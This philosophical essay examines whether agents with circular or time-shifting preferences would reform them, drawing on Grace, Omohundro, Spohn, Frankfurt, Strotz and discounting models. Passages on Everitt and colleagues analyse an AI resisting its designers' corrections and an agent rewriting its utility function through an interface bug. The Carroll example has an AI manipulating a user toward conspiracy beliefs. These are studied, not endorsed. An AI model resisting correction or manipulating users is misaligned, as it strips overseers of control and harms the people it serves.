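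The cost c covers only making the change. If the new preferences are slower to use, that lowers V(Q) rather than raising c. A comment on *Agency and Coherence* compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an agent that takes only 0.99 units but is incoherent on 1% of its steps. The commenter calculates that the faster agent wins on average when the task is at most 68 steps deep. This is right if a single incoherent step makes the faster agent lose, because its chance of avoiding one is 0.99^68, or just over a half, for 68 steps and just under a half for 69.

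A harder problem is that V may not exist. If P is a cycle of three preferences, V(P) is undefined, and the comparison is open to Carlsmith's objection that such an agent has no well-defined incentives yet. One response is that the agent already has a utility function, the one it would arrive at on reflection, and only has to work out what it is. Carlsmith suspects that people often say this because they find it confusing to think about an agent without a utility function.

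Some options can be compared even without a single V. The two drivers have no common scale for northward and eastward progress, but driving north-east is better than taking turns by both their standards. Similarly, if an agent judges a change by several preferences, each of which ranks its own futures consistently, then the change is better for the agent if it is better by all of them, counting any losses from making it. If it is better by some and worse by others, it can't be judged overall until the agent decides how to weigh them. The method fails completely if the preferences are only dispositions to pick one item from a pair, since these don't rank whole futures.

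### An agent with a library to build

Suppose an agent with the preferences in Gustafsson's example holds A and has 100 units of money. Each step round the circle costs 1 unit, and the agent expects to go round ten times. It is also raising money for a library, which will get whatever money the agent has left at the end. Ten rounds of three steps cost 30 units, so the library would get 70.

The agent could instead spend 5 units on reversing its preference for C over A. It would then rank A first, B second and C third. Since it already holds A, it would refuse every trade, and the library would get 95. If V is the amount the agent has left for the library before it pays for the reform, V(P) is 70, V(Q) is 100 and c is 5:

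100 − 5 = 95 > 70.

Reform is worth its price if the agent expects to take more than five steps, which is less than two full rounds. The other possibilities look like this:

| What the agent does | Spent on steps | Spent on reform | Left for the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the circle, goes round ten times | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Keeps the circle, meets a trader who never stops | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reforms and ranks A first | 0 | 5 | 95 |
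| Reforms and ranks C first | 1 | 5 | 94 |
| Reforms and ranks B first | 2 | 5 | 93 |

The last two rows cost a little more because the agent doesn't yet hold its new favourite and has to trade for it. Judged by the library's funds alone, A is slightly better, but only because the agent happened to be holding it. The library gives the agent a strong reason to get rid of the circle but almost no reason to prefer one way of doing so. The agent might toss a coin. Carlsmith grants that this would be less arbitrary but says the agent will still lose something it cares about however the coin lands.

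Now suppose there is no library and leftover money is worth nothing to the agent. The agent holds A after ten rounds whether it keeps its circular preferences or reforms and ranks A first. Neither future is better according to any of its three preferences, so none of them gives it a reason to reform. The preferences also had no influence, because the agent would have ended up with A even if it had never held them.

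Whether reform would be better for the agent depends on where the trading stops. After 28 steps the unreformed agent would hold C, which it prefers to A, so by that preference reforming would have been a mistake. After 29 steps it would hold B, which it ranks below A, so reforming would have been an improvement. Choosing a different favourite doesn't help, because the agent will always have a present preference for some other item over it. The circular preferences by themselves therefore don't support any particular reform, or reform in general.

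Grace's doubt also applies to the library, because the agent considered each of its thirty payments an improvement. AI Impacts allows that an agent might infer from such a series of payments that losing money is good.

The agent's foresight partly explains the change. Because the agent can predict all thirty steps, it can compare the two futures directly. Both contain the same item, so it prefers the one with more money for the library. An agent that only compared neighbouring steps would never face this choice. But the comparison relies on one of the agent's preferences, and thirty others went the opposite way. It remains unclear why the agent should use its preference about the library to judge its circular preferences, rather than the reverse.

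The example also depends on the agent being willing to spend its library fund on A, B and C. One person who replied to Grace's question suggested that people contain their incoherence by refusing to trade sacred values for secular ones, or by trading in only one direction. If the agent already treated its library fund as sacred and never spent it on A, B or C, its circular trades would cost the library nothing, and it would have no reason to change its preferences for the library's sake.

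The agent could even choose this arrangement as its remedy. Suppose it can pay 1 unit to lock away most of its money, leaving 3 to spend on trades. The library then gets 96, which is better than under any of the reforms in the table, and the agent still has circular preferences. The fourth premise requires a set of preferences, or a rule for acting on the old ones, that would serve the agent better, but the result need not be coherent.

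### The gym membership

Grace gives an example of an agent with a less artificial conflict, Assistant-Bot, which buys things for a user. It offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Finally, it accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Her original membership cost $5 a week and allowed daytime and evening visits, so she is paying an extra $52 a year for less access.

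Grace suggests that Assistant-Bot might have wanted this because it prefers talking to the gym's sales bot over ending the conversation, like the customer who enjoys the waiter's trips to the kitchen. She supposes instead that it wants the user to have a gym membership, to have a better one, and to have money, and that it weighs these against each other inconsistently. Let m and d be the weekly values that it puts on morning classes and on other daytime visits. It paid $2 for the classes, so m is at least 2. It gave up both the classes and the daytime visits for $1, so m + d is at most 1. Since d can't be negative, no values satisfy both conditions.

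Grace argues that Assistant-Bot has a reason to change its policy, because the policy gives money away for nothing and Assistant-Bot prefers money to nothing. If the policy comes from something like preferences, the natural way to change it is to make those preferences more coherent. Her account supplies the third and fourth premises of the six-step argument and assumes that Assistant-Bot can notice the pattern and correct it.

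The preference for money plays the same role as the library, and Grace later doubted that such a preference should take priority over the ones that led to the loss. Assistant-Bot can answer this doubt better than an agent that has only circular preferences. It is inconsistent about how much money a better membership is worth, but it always prefers that the user have more money and always prefers that she have a better membership. The $5 membership is better than the evening-only one on both counts, so Assistant-Bot can recognise it as an improvement without first deciding how much money a gym visit is worth, just as the two drivers could agree to go north-east.

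This reasoning supports some reforms better than others. If Assistant-Bot settled on valuing morning classes at $1 a week, it would refuse the upgrade and keep the $5 membership, which is plainly better than what it has now. If it settled on $3, it would accept the upgrade, refuse the discount and pay $7. That valuation is equally coherent, but the result is better than the evening-only membership at $6 only if the classes and daytime visits are together worth more than $1 a week, and Assistant-Bot's two decisions are inconsistent on that point.

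Assistant-Bot also has to consider future purchases. It could correct this mistake without changing its preferences, by asking the gym for its old membership back. It has a reason to change its preferences only if it expects to accept the upgrade again, or to waste money in the same way on train tickets and phone contracts. The money it has already lost is relevant only as evidence of whether it will do so.

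### What Grace's respondents said

People who replied to her question in June 2021 gave different answers. One pointed out that creatures that oscillate endlessly tend to die out, so selection, rather than self-modification, would explain coherence. Another said they were happiest when they didn't feel like an agent at all, and that the need to be an efficient agent arises only in adversity. The third premise holds only weakly for someone like this.

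A third respondent observed that noise in human brains makes close choices random, and that choosing at random is the best strategy in rock paper scissors, because an opponent can exploit a player with any fixed favourite. So unpredictability sometimes protects against exploitation, but it doesn't require incoherence, because a player with a utility function can also choose at random when the options are equally good.

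The longest reply came closest to the argument from foreseen influence. The respondent wrote that people have preferences about the future and will presumably design AI systems to bring about the futures they prefer. They wouldn't want a system that concludes that all futures are equally good. The respondent then used the human brain as a model of how a mind might avoid that conclusion. People can't hold an entire future situation in mind, so they attend to some aspects and ignore others, which makes circular preferences likely.

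In the example, the prize is five lovely plates (A), five lovely plates with ten ugly ones (B), or five plates that are just OK (C). Offered A or B, the winner takes B because it has more plates and she can keep the ugly ones as spares. Offered B or C, she takes C because the average quality is higher. Offered C or A, she takes A because those plates are nicer. The respondent based this loosely on an example in Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and did not know of anyone who had tried the exact experiment, so these choices are only a plausible guess about what people would do.

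If someone charged her a quarter for each switch, she would have A again after three switches and be 75 cents poorer. The respondent expected her to notice this quickly by comparing what she has now with what she had three switches ago, see that she was worse off in every respect, and stop. She wouldn't need foresight to do this, but once she had noticed the pattern, she could expect it to continue.

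The respondent thought that people naturally also prefer to reduce conflicts among their other preferences. Acting on this preference lets them better satisfy all their preferences about the future at once. They gradually form habits of noticing when they are working at cross-purposes and stopping, and they keep these habits because they help. The respondent compared this to a market, which becomes more consistent as traders look for price differences to exploit. This would explain Grace's impression that people grow more coherent over time. However, much of this change is closer to learning than to self-modification, since reinforcement can build a habit without anyone deciding to adopt it.

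The claim that all the preferences gain is plausible for the plates. The winner wants more plates and nicer ones, and each wish ranks the three prizes consistently. B has the most plates, while A and C have the same number. A's plates are the nicest on average, followed by C's and then B's. Since C has as many plates as A but worse ones, it can't come out ahead of A however she weighs the two wishes. She can settle on A or B and keep her quarters.

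The claim is false for an agent whose three preferences are only dispositions to choose from pairs, because any way of breaking the circle overrides one of them. This agent could still break the circle because it prefers less conflict. But it would then be judging its other preferences by that one, and would need to keep doing so even when one of them favoured leaving the circle alone.

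## Must some preferences be more basic than others?

An agent that considers changing its preferences has to judge the change by some standard. Omohundro expected self-improving systems both to make their goals coherent and to protect them, and these predictions seem to conflict. The man with circular preferences about pizza can't become coherent without giving up at least one of them, but the drive to protect his goals would count against giving up any.

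There is no conflict if some of the agent's preferences are basic, meaning that it keeps using them to judge proposed changes to the others. It can then change the others to serve the basic ones. The agent saving for a library did this when it paid to break the circle in its preferences and still wanted the library as much as before. It is less clear what makes a preference basic, or whether every incoherent agent has basic preferences.

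### Why agents protect their goals

Everitt and colleagues tested Omohundro's claim about goal preservation in a mathematical model. At every step, their agent acts on the world and selects the utility function, or the whole decision procedure, that it will use at the next step. It can leave itself unchanged by selecting the one it already has. The model exaggerates what real agents can do, because it allows any modification at any time. But an agent that would leave itself unchanged with this much freedom would also do so with less.

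Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that assigns the maximum value, 1, to everything. To add some numbers, suppose the agent expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it goes on caring about chess, and only 5 if it stops. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so:

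- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. After the command, every game counts as 1 whether it wins or loses, so it compares 100 with 60 and types the command.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its current utility function but overlooks how the change will affect its behaviour. It expects to win 60 games either way, so it is indifferent and may type the command by accident.
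- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its current utility function, but it predicts that its altered self would play badly. It compares 5 with 60 and leaves itself alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, any modified version of it will act just as well, judged by the original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a modified version might act badly in others that never come up. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its effects and judges them by its current utility function.

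"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal, which may not suit everyone else. A realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers built it to learn its utility function over time by letting the function change, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

An incoherent agent has no current utility function by which to judge a reform of its preferences. If it judged by its new preferences instead, no reform would score higher than assigning a utility of 1 to everything, like the hedonistic chess player. The agent would then be perfectly coherent, since a constant utility function has no circles or gaps, but it would no longer care about anything. To choose a reform that serves what it cares about now, it has to find a standard among its present preferences.

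### Ends and means

In the most familiar sense, a preference for an end is more basic than a preference for a means to that end. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, calls a preference extrinsic if it depends on the agent's beliefs about means and ends, and intrinsic otherwise. If an agent rationally changes those beliefs, it is also rational for the agent to change the preferences that depend on them.

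Suppose a café owner prefers coffee supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and cares only about price. At least one of these preferences must rest on a mistake, because A can't be cheaper than B, B cheaper than C and C cheaper than A. She can look up the prices, find the mistake and correct it. The correction doesn't change her preference for cheap coffee, so a realistic agent would make it.

Now suppose she has no mistaken beliefs about the suppliers but cares about price, taste and speed of delivery. She prefers whichever of two suppliers does better on at least two of these:

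| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Taste | B | C | A |
| Delivery | C | A | B |

A beats B on price and delivery, B beats C on price and taste, and C beats A on taste and delivery. Her preferences again run in a circle, even though she ranks the suppliers consistently by each of her three goals. To remove the circle, she has to change how she combines the goals, for example by deciding how much money better taste is worth.

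A further goal might settle this. If she cares about price, taste and delivery only because she wants the café to stay open, she can try to estimate how much each contributes to that. But she may also want to be proud of the coffee, and then she has to weigh pride against staying open. Her chains of reasons probably stop at preferences that she has for no further reason. They can't go back forever, because a finite mind can't hold an endless series of preferences, and if they ran in a loop, each preference would be part of its own justification. Different chains may stop at different preferences, and those preferences may conflict.

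So the regress stops, but it may stop at preferences that conflict. The man with the pizza may already be at that point if he simply likes one topping more than the other in each pair. His preference for keeping his money would then be just one more thing he wants for its own sake, as Grace's doubt implies.

When people choose inconsistently, economists often treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to reconstruct the consistent preferences they assume lie behind it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this approach, which treats each person as having an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences emerge once the errors are removed. The approach works when the café owner has misread a price list. But when she is torn among price, taste and delivery, she has made no error whose correction would reveal a ranking of suppliers.

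### Preferences about preferences

Some preferences are about other preferences, so they might seem a better basis for judging those preferences. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. In his best-known case, an unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called this last kind of want a second-order volition. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, describes a wanton, Frankfurt's term for someone with no second-order volitions, as a person who doesn't care which desires move them.

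In 1974 the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey discussed the same structure in terms of preferences. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining and yet prefer to have the opposite preference. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner says this might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her smoking, that she has certain feelings and ways of talking about quitting, or that she would edit an advanced AI's code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner doesn't think these have a common essence. Only the willingness to take the pill directly predicts that she would modify herself.

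A second-order preference gives an agent a reason to change that doesn't depend on money. It also determines which preference she should change, which a money pump doesn't. A smoker who wishes she preferred to abstain should stop preferring cigarettes, rather than give up the wish. However, a second-order preference need not favor coherence. A judge might want to stay torn between mercy and severity because she thinks it makes her careful. And a machine that has only a table of pairwise rules has no second-order preferences, so it has no reason of this kind to revise the table.

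Second-order preferences can also conflict. A surgeon with young children may want to care most about her work and also want to care most about her family. She could appeal to her third-order preferences about which of these wants should prevail, but those might conflict too. Frankfurt accepted that nothing in principle limits the number of levels, but he thought a person can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of her desires. This describes how people often stop, but it doesn't help predict what an agent will do if it hasn't yet identified with either desire.

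Higher-order preferences don't automatically have more authority than lower-order ones. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are just more desires, so introducing them only adds more competitors. Consider someone whose upbringing makes her ashamed of loving to dance. She wants to lose the desire to dance, but on reflection she might decide that she should lose the shame instead. She would then be using a first-order desire to judge a second-order one. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* more modestly proposes that economists use second-order preferences as further evidence of what people value and who they wish to become.

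Whether an agent has a consistent second-order preference is partly an empirical question. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) models a person whose preferences depend on a limited set of attributes. When she notices a new attribute, she decides whether to let it influence her future choices. For example, an employer who notices that race is affecting his hiring may decide to ignore it from then on. The paper works out when such choices maximise a preference about preferences, so the model allows for people who change their preferences deliberately without following a consistent plan.

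Even a consistent second-order preference may not last. Steiner points out that when someone changes her preferences, for instance by developing more empathy, she probably also changes her preferences about what to become next. She may then approve of each change by the standard she has at the time, although she would have rejected the whole series at the start. An agent can carry out a single reform if it has a preference by which to judge that reform, but it will keep changing in the same direction only if the preference survives the changes or the agent protects it.

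### Stronger and more central preferences

Perhaps the basic preferences are the strongest ones. Suppose an agent would pay up to $5 to have A rather than B, $3 to have B rather than C, and $1 to have C rather than A. These preferences form a cycle, which the agent can break by giving up the weakest, its preference for C over A. It then keeps the two preferences it cares about most, ranking A above B and B above C.

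This wouldn't work if the agent would pay $3 in each case. It would also fail if the amounts changed with the circumstances, so that the preference for C over A was weakest on Monday and strongest on Friday. The agent also needs some reason to give up the weakest preference, and its three preferences, which are about A, B and C, don't provide one. The agent might have a fourth preference for losing as little as possible, measured in money, but then that preference is the basic one.

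Strength is also a poor guide to which preferences people use to judge the rest. An addict's craving may be his strongest desire when he feels it and still be the one he would most like to be rid of. If people always judged their other preferences by their strongest one, he would have to judge his wish to quit by his craving.

Another possibility is that basic preferences are the most central ones, those an agent can't change without also changing many other preferences and plans. Someone who stopped caring whether her children were safe would have to rethink where she lives, how she drives and what she does with her savings. If she stopped preferring onion to pineapple, she would only have to change her pizza order. An agent that wants to avoid disruption will therefore tend to keep its central preferences and change others instead.

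Centrality doesn't lead to a regress, because a preference can be central without the agent having any further preference about it. But centrality only helps to predict which preferences will survive a reform, and doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to reform. A conflict among minor preferences is easy to repair but often also easy to live with. A conflict between two central preferences, like the surgeon's, probably harms her much more, yet an agent that protects whatever is central would leave both preferences unchanged.

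### Which standpoint should judge?

So far the agent has used its present preferences to judge the change. But people sometimes put off a decision because they expect to see things differently later and would rather rely on that later view. Spohn discusses two strategies for an agent that expects its preferences to change. In sophisticated choice, the agent predicts what its later preferences will lead it to do and chooses what is best now given that prediction. In resolute choice, it plans its later actions according to its present preferences and sticks to the plan. He thinks that each can be reasonable, and that the standard decision tree leaves out the information needed to choose between them.

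He supports this with two cases. In one, a man is reading a travel agency's beautiful brochure late in the evening and longs to book a holiday for €3,000. He can resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or he can sleep on it and see whether he still wants to go. In the other, the man is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell souvenirs for €20, or perhaps €5 after bargaining. He doesn't want any, but he may change his mind if he listens to the hawkers. He can decide to ignore them or to hear them out.

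Spohn represents both cases by the same tree. The man now assigns 1 to one action and 0 to the other. He can make sure he keeps this preference, or he can accept an even chance that it will reverse. Yet it seems reasonable to sleep on the holiday decision and to ignore the hawkers. According to Spohn, the tree leaves out whether the man regards the later situation as better or worse for making decisions. He trusts himself more after a night's sleep and less after a sales pitch. Spohn also allows that another person might trust her rare moments of excitement more than her sober moods.

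Spohn also gives a less convincing pair of cases about changing beliefs. A patient can take a medical test that may reveal whether he has a disease, and a traveller may forget one of the two possible departure times of his train. To fit both cases to the same tree, Spohn has to assume that whenever the traveller forgets a time, it happens to be the wrong one. Forgetting would then help him as much as the test helps the patient. If what he forgets is unrelated to the actual timetable, the probabilities are different, and he can already conclude by ordinary calculation that he should write the times down. The holiday and souvenir cases don't depend on such a coincidence.

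An incoherent agent might apply Spohn's idea by treating its coherent successor as the better judge, but it needs a reason to think so. If it trusts its successor for being coherent, that trust depends on a preference for coherence it already has. If it trusts its successor because the successor will have thought for longer, it has a reason to think for longer, whether or not that leads to coherence. Either way, it decides using a present preference about which of its future selves to trust.

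Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. In one example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now, but once he believed the theories he would want to see more of them. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so over three or more steps it does best by converting him. If it scores every step by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, but if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, he would remain one. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers could describe a different case in which the influence may seem desirable. They compare eight standards for judging the system's behaviour and find that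 each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Someone might also compromise between the two standpoints. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model in which people choose the worldviews by which they evaluate their experiences. When a person evaluates the future, she gives some weight to her current worldview and the rest to the one she expects to have. The more "mindset flexibility" she has, the more weight she gives to the worldview she expects to have.

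Let λ be the weight on the current worldview, and take a woman with an ambitious outlook who rates long working hours at 6 and short ones at 2. She could adopt a contented outlook, which rates short hours at 10 and long ones at 3. If she stays ambitious and works long hours, the result is worth 6 to her. If she becomes contented and works short hours, it is worth

λ × 2 + (1 − λ) × 10 = 10 − 8λ.

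She changes her outlook if λ is below 1/2 and keeps it if λ is above 1/2. At λ = 1 she judges everything by her current outlook, as a realistic agent does, and at λ = 0 she is like a hedonistic agent. Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that a person who puts enough weight on her current worldview will keep it if the best action under that worldview has a higher value under it than under any other.

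The result changes if long hours also score above 6 on the contented outlook. She then moves step by step through mixtures of the two outlooks until she is wholly contented. This happens for any λ below 1, although a high λ may slow her down. At each step she evaluates the future partly by an outlook that has already shifted, much as Steiner's account suggests.

Bernheim and colleagues also consider naive people, who wrongly expect to keep whatever worldview they choose next. Even these people can't cycle among unmixed worldviews. Each new worldview must give the action it leads to a higher rating than the previous worldview gave its own action, so with a finite number of actions they eventually stop. But this argument depends on comparing ratings across worldviews on a single scale. An agent with only three pairwise preferences has no such scale, and no λ to set how far it trusts the preferences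 it would have after a change.

### Preferences of equal standing

An agent may not need a preference that ranks above the others if a single reform would better satisfy all of them. Suppose it has a free weekend and two motives. One assigns a value of 1 to reaching the coast, the other assigns 1 to reaching a monastery in the mountains, and each assigns 0 to everything else. The agent acts on each motive in alternate hours, so it drives back and forth all weekend and reaches neither place.

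It could instead flip a coin on Friday evening and drive wherever the coin tells it to. By each motive, this is worth

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5,

compared with 0 for alternating. Both motives therefore favour the coin, and neither has to be more basic than the other. Nor does the coin have to be fair. A 60% chance of the coast gives 0.6 by one motive and 0.4 by the other, and both are still better than 0. The motives favour different odds, and the agent would have to settle on some, but any odds that give both places a chance are better than carrying on as before.

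The agent has to keep the losing motive from controlling the car again after the toss, so it must change how it makes decisions, but it doesn't have to change what it wants. Its wish to see the coast and its wish to see the monastery have been taking turns determining where it drives. The agent judges this arrangement by those same two wishes, and it gives up only the arrangement. The two wishes are therefore more basic than what changes, although they conflict with each other and just happen to both favor ending the arrangement.

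No change would be better by both motives if they were directly opposed, like the drivers who wanted to go north and south. Suppose each hour with the window open is worth 1 by one motive, and each hour with it shut is worth 1 by the other. Over ten hours, alternating is worth 5 by each motive. A coin toss that fixes the window for the whole day also has an expected value of 5 by each, so switching to it is no better by either. Keeping the window open all day is worth 10 by one and 0 by the other. The two values add up to 10 whatever the agent does, so it can't raise one without lowering the other.

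If an agent has only a circle of three preferences, agreement is harder still. Every strict ranking of the three items reverses at least one preference, and three of the six rankings reverse only one.

Choosing at random doesn't help here as it did with the car. If the agent picks at random among the three rankings that reverse only one preference, each of its preferences has a 2/3 chance of surviving. But an unreformed agent that has to choose between two of the items always gets the one it prefers, so for such choices the lottery is worse for all three preferences. The lottery doesn't have this drawback when the agent has to choose from all three items at once, since it prefers another item to whichever one it takes. Even then, none of its three preferences gives it a reason to adopt a ranking rather than simply pick an item.

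Many human conflicts are more like the weekend trip than the circle. People torn between two careers, for example, can often see that switching every month would be bad for both.

### Long-term and short-term motives

Motives may also differ in how far into the future they extend. Jake Mendel, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of someone who got drunk at a party and feels terrible and unproductive the next morning. He has a short-term motive to drink and have fun and a long-term motive to get things done. That morning, the long-term motive gives him a reason to commit to not drinking at future parties. The short-term motive gives him little reason to object, because it hardly concerns future parties.

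This asymmetry doesn't depend on the long-term motive being stronger, more central or of a higher order. The desire to drink may easily be stronger at the party, but it lapses between parties, while the wish to be productive still gives him a reason to act. If he can make a commitment that will hold, he can make it then, when he has almost no desire against it. We would therefore expect long-term motives to eventually prevail in an agent that reflects on its conflicts and can change itself.

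Yet many people keep partying for years. Someone who often uses Mendel's example has several guesses about why. A short-term motive is hard to suppress completely, especially a deeply ingrained one, and friends and advertisements keep reviving it. The motive may also be partly long-term. A person who makes partying part of his identity and social image has a reason to protect next month's parties as well as enjoy tonight's, and he can then foresee and resist an attempt to give them up.

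The first two explanations concern how well people can change themselves, so they might not apply to an AI system that could edit its own motives. The last would still apply, because a motive that extends into the future gives an agent a reason to defend it. Mendel's asymmetry also doesn't favor either motive when both are long-term, as with the surgeon's work and family. Each gives her a reason to oppose a change that would suppress it, so unless she has a further preference that settles the conflict, she has to find an arrangement that is better by the standards of both.

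## Would an agent whose preferences shift over time fix them?

An agent whose preferences shift over time, like the one that sold its claim to a red ball on Monday and bought it back on Tuesday, disagrees with itself only from one day to the next. It is an easier case than the man with the pizza because each morning it has a ranking of whole futures, which he lacks, and it can use today's ranking to judge the preferences it expects to have tomorrow. If those preferences will lead it to do something it now considers a mistake, it has a reason to change them. Grace's doubt about which preference to judge by doesn't arise here, because nothing the agent wants today counts in favour of the mistake.

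### How discounting makes preferences shift

The best-studied shifts come from discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the further away it is. In the standard model, exponential discounting, a reward of x that is t days away is now worth

δ^t × x,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent will have to choose between X on day 1 and Y on day 2. On day 0 it wants to take X if δX is greater than δ²Y. On day 1 it will take X if X is greater than δY. Dividing the first condition by δ gives the second, so on day 1 the agent does what it wanted to do on day 0.

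A present-biased agent gives extra weight to whatever it can have immediately. In a simple version, a reward of x is worth x today, and if it is t days away it is worth

β × δ^t × x,

where β is less than 1. Let β be 1/2 and δ be 1, so that every later reward counts half, however much later it comes. The agent will have to choose between 10 on day 1 and 15 on day 2. Today the 10 is worth 5 to it and the 15 is worth 7.5, so it wants to wait for the 15. But on day 1 the 10 is available immediately and is worth the full 10, while the 15 is still worth 7.5. The agent takes the 10, although it has learned nothing new.

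By today's preferences, this will be a loss of 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, so the agent would give up as much as 2.5 today to change the preference it will have on day 1.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) showed that if an agent weights rewards only by how far away they are, it is sure to stick to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate. He distinguished a reward's distance in time from its calendar date. For example, he might look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is his birthday, but only the nearness can make him change his mind as the day approaches.

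Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose discounting may change with age. They proved that an agent is consistent exactly when the weights it later gives to the remaining dates are a fixed multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start. The agent in the example fails this test. On day 0 it gives days 1 and 2 a weight of 1/2 each, but on day 1 it gives them weights of 1 and 1/2, and no single multiplier turns the first pair into the second.

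It is less clear how many people are like this. In *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015), students at a Canadian university chose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later. They made this choice both for payments starting immediately and for payments starting four or five weeks later, and chose again when those weeks had passed. At least half were consistent over time. About half of the rest had shown no present bias at the outset, since they had treated the near and distant pairs alike.

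These students could not have predicted their change of mind from their first answers. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) models an agent that might behave this way. It discounts at a constant rate on any given day, but the rate changes from one day to the next. The model assumes the agent knows how its rate will change. Without that knowledge, it would have no reason to fix its preferences. A present-biased agent can predict its change more easily, because it only has to realise that tomorrow it will feel about tomorrow as it now feels about today.

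### Planning around the shift, or preventing it

Strotz called people who don't recognise the conflict "spendthrifts". On day 0 such a person sincerely plans to wait for the 15, but on day 1 she takes the 10. Lattimore and Hutter describe a more extreme case, an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can claim a prize of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait one more step, so it never claims a prize.

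Such a heavy loss requires a large shift. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if an agent's weights change only slightly from one step to the next, its total loss, judged by its original weights, is no more than roughly the sum of those changes. An exponential discounter with rounding errors therefore loses little from them and has little to gain by removing them. But small changes can add up over enough steps.

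Someone who recognises the conflict can work around it by choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. This can leave her worse off by her own standards. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* describes a person who likes to watch television during her coffee break. She would rather watch one episode than none, and none than two. But she knows that after the first episode she will want a second and will watch it. So she watches none, even though she prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break.

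In a numerical example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take an option worth 8 immediately or pursue one worth 9. It predicts that its later self would turn down the 9 for something the agent now values at only 5, so it takes the 8. Changing its later preferences would gain it just 1 more. An agent that didn't foresee the conflict would end up with 5. It could have gained 4 from the same change, but it wouldn't know it had a reason to make it.

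Strotz's other remedy is precommitment, which means acting now to restrict what one will do later. He opens his article with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses asks to be tied up, and to be tied tighter if he begs for release. Strotz chose to receive his own salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money earlier. He thought people should expect to regret their commitments at times, since a commitment nobody would ever want to break would have no purpose.

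He also asked why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will also give something up to keep their options open. This applies to self-modification too. If the 15 might turn out to be a 9, the agent would do better to change how it weighs the two days and leave the decision for day 1 than to commit itself to waiting whatever happens.

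### The utility function an artificial agent would write

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can rewrite how it weighs the future, which most people can't do. They argue that an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly have time-inconsistent preferences, because most ways of discounting the future are inconsistent. Exponential discounting is consistent, but it doesn't follow from the usual axioms of rationality. Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

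Their agent multiplies a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t), the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. On Monday it learns that it will have to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth

1/2 × 16 = 8 and 1/3 × 30 = 10,

so it hopes that it will wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, and it takes the 16.

An agent may have reason to change its utility function if this makes other agents behave better, and Miller and Yampolskiy treat the agent's future selves as, in a sense, other agents. The agent begins by maximising

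Σ 1/(1 + t) × U(r_t),

where r_t is the amount of resources it consumes t periods from now, U(r_t) is the utility it gets from them in that period, and Σ adds up all periods from the present onward. If it can easily rewrite this function, it will replace it with

Σ 1/(1 + t + m) × U(r_t),

where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. As a date gets closer, t falls and m rises by the same amount, so the date keeps its weight. Wednesday has a weight of 1/3 on Monday, on Tuesday and on Wednesday itself. On Tuesday the rewritten agent still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits.

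Miller and Yampolskiy say that an agent can't, by definition, accept that it will weigh periods differently in the future, because its utility function already includes those weights. If on Monday it were content with the weights it will have on Tuesday, those would be its weights on Monday too. But abramdemski (2012), in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, suggests that people can resolve the inconsistency in either direction. They can make their future selves conform to their present preferences, or they can accept that they will always discount steeply and learn to live in the present.

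The two views are compatible if accepting one's later preferences is a change of present preferences. Someone who learns to live in the present accepts Tuesday's choice because she has given up the standard she held on Monday. An agent that judges the change by its present weights would not give up its standard. A person might, if she finds it too hard to control her later self and is tired of the conflict.

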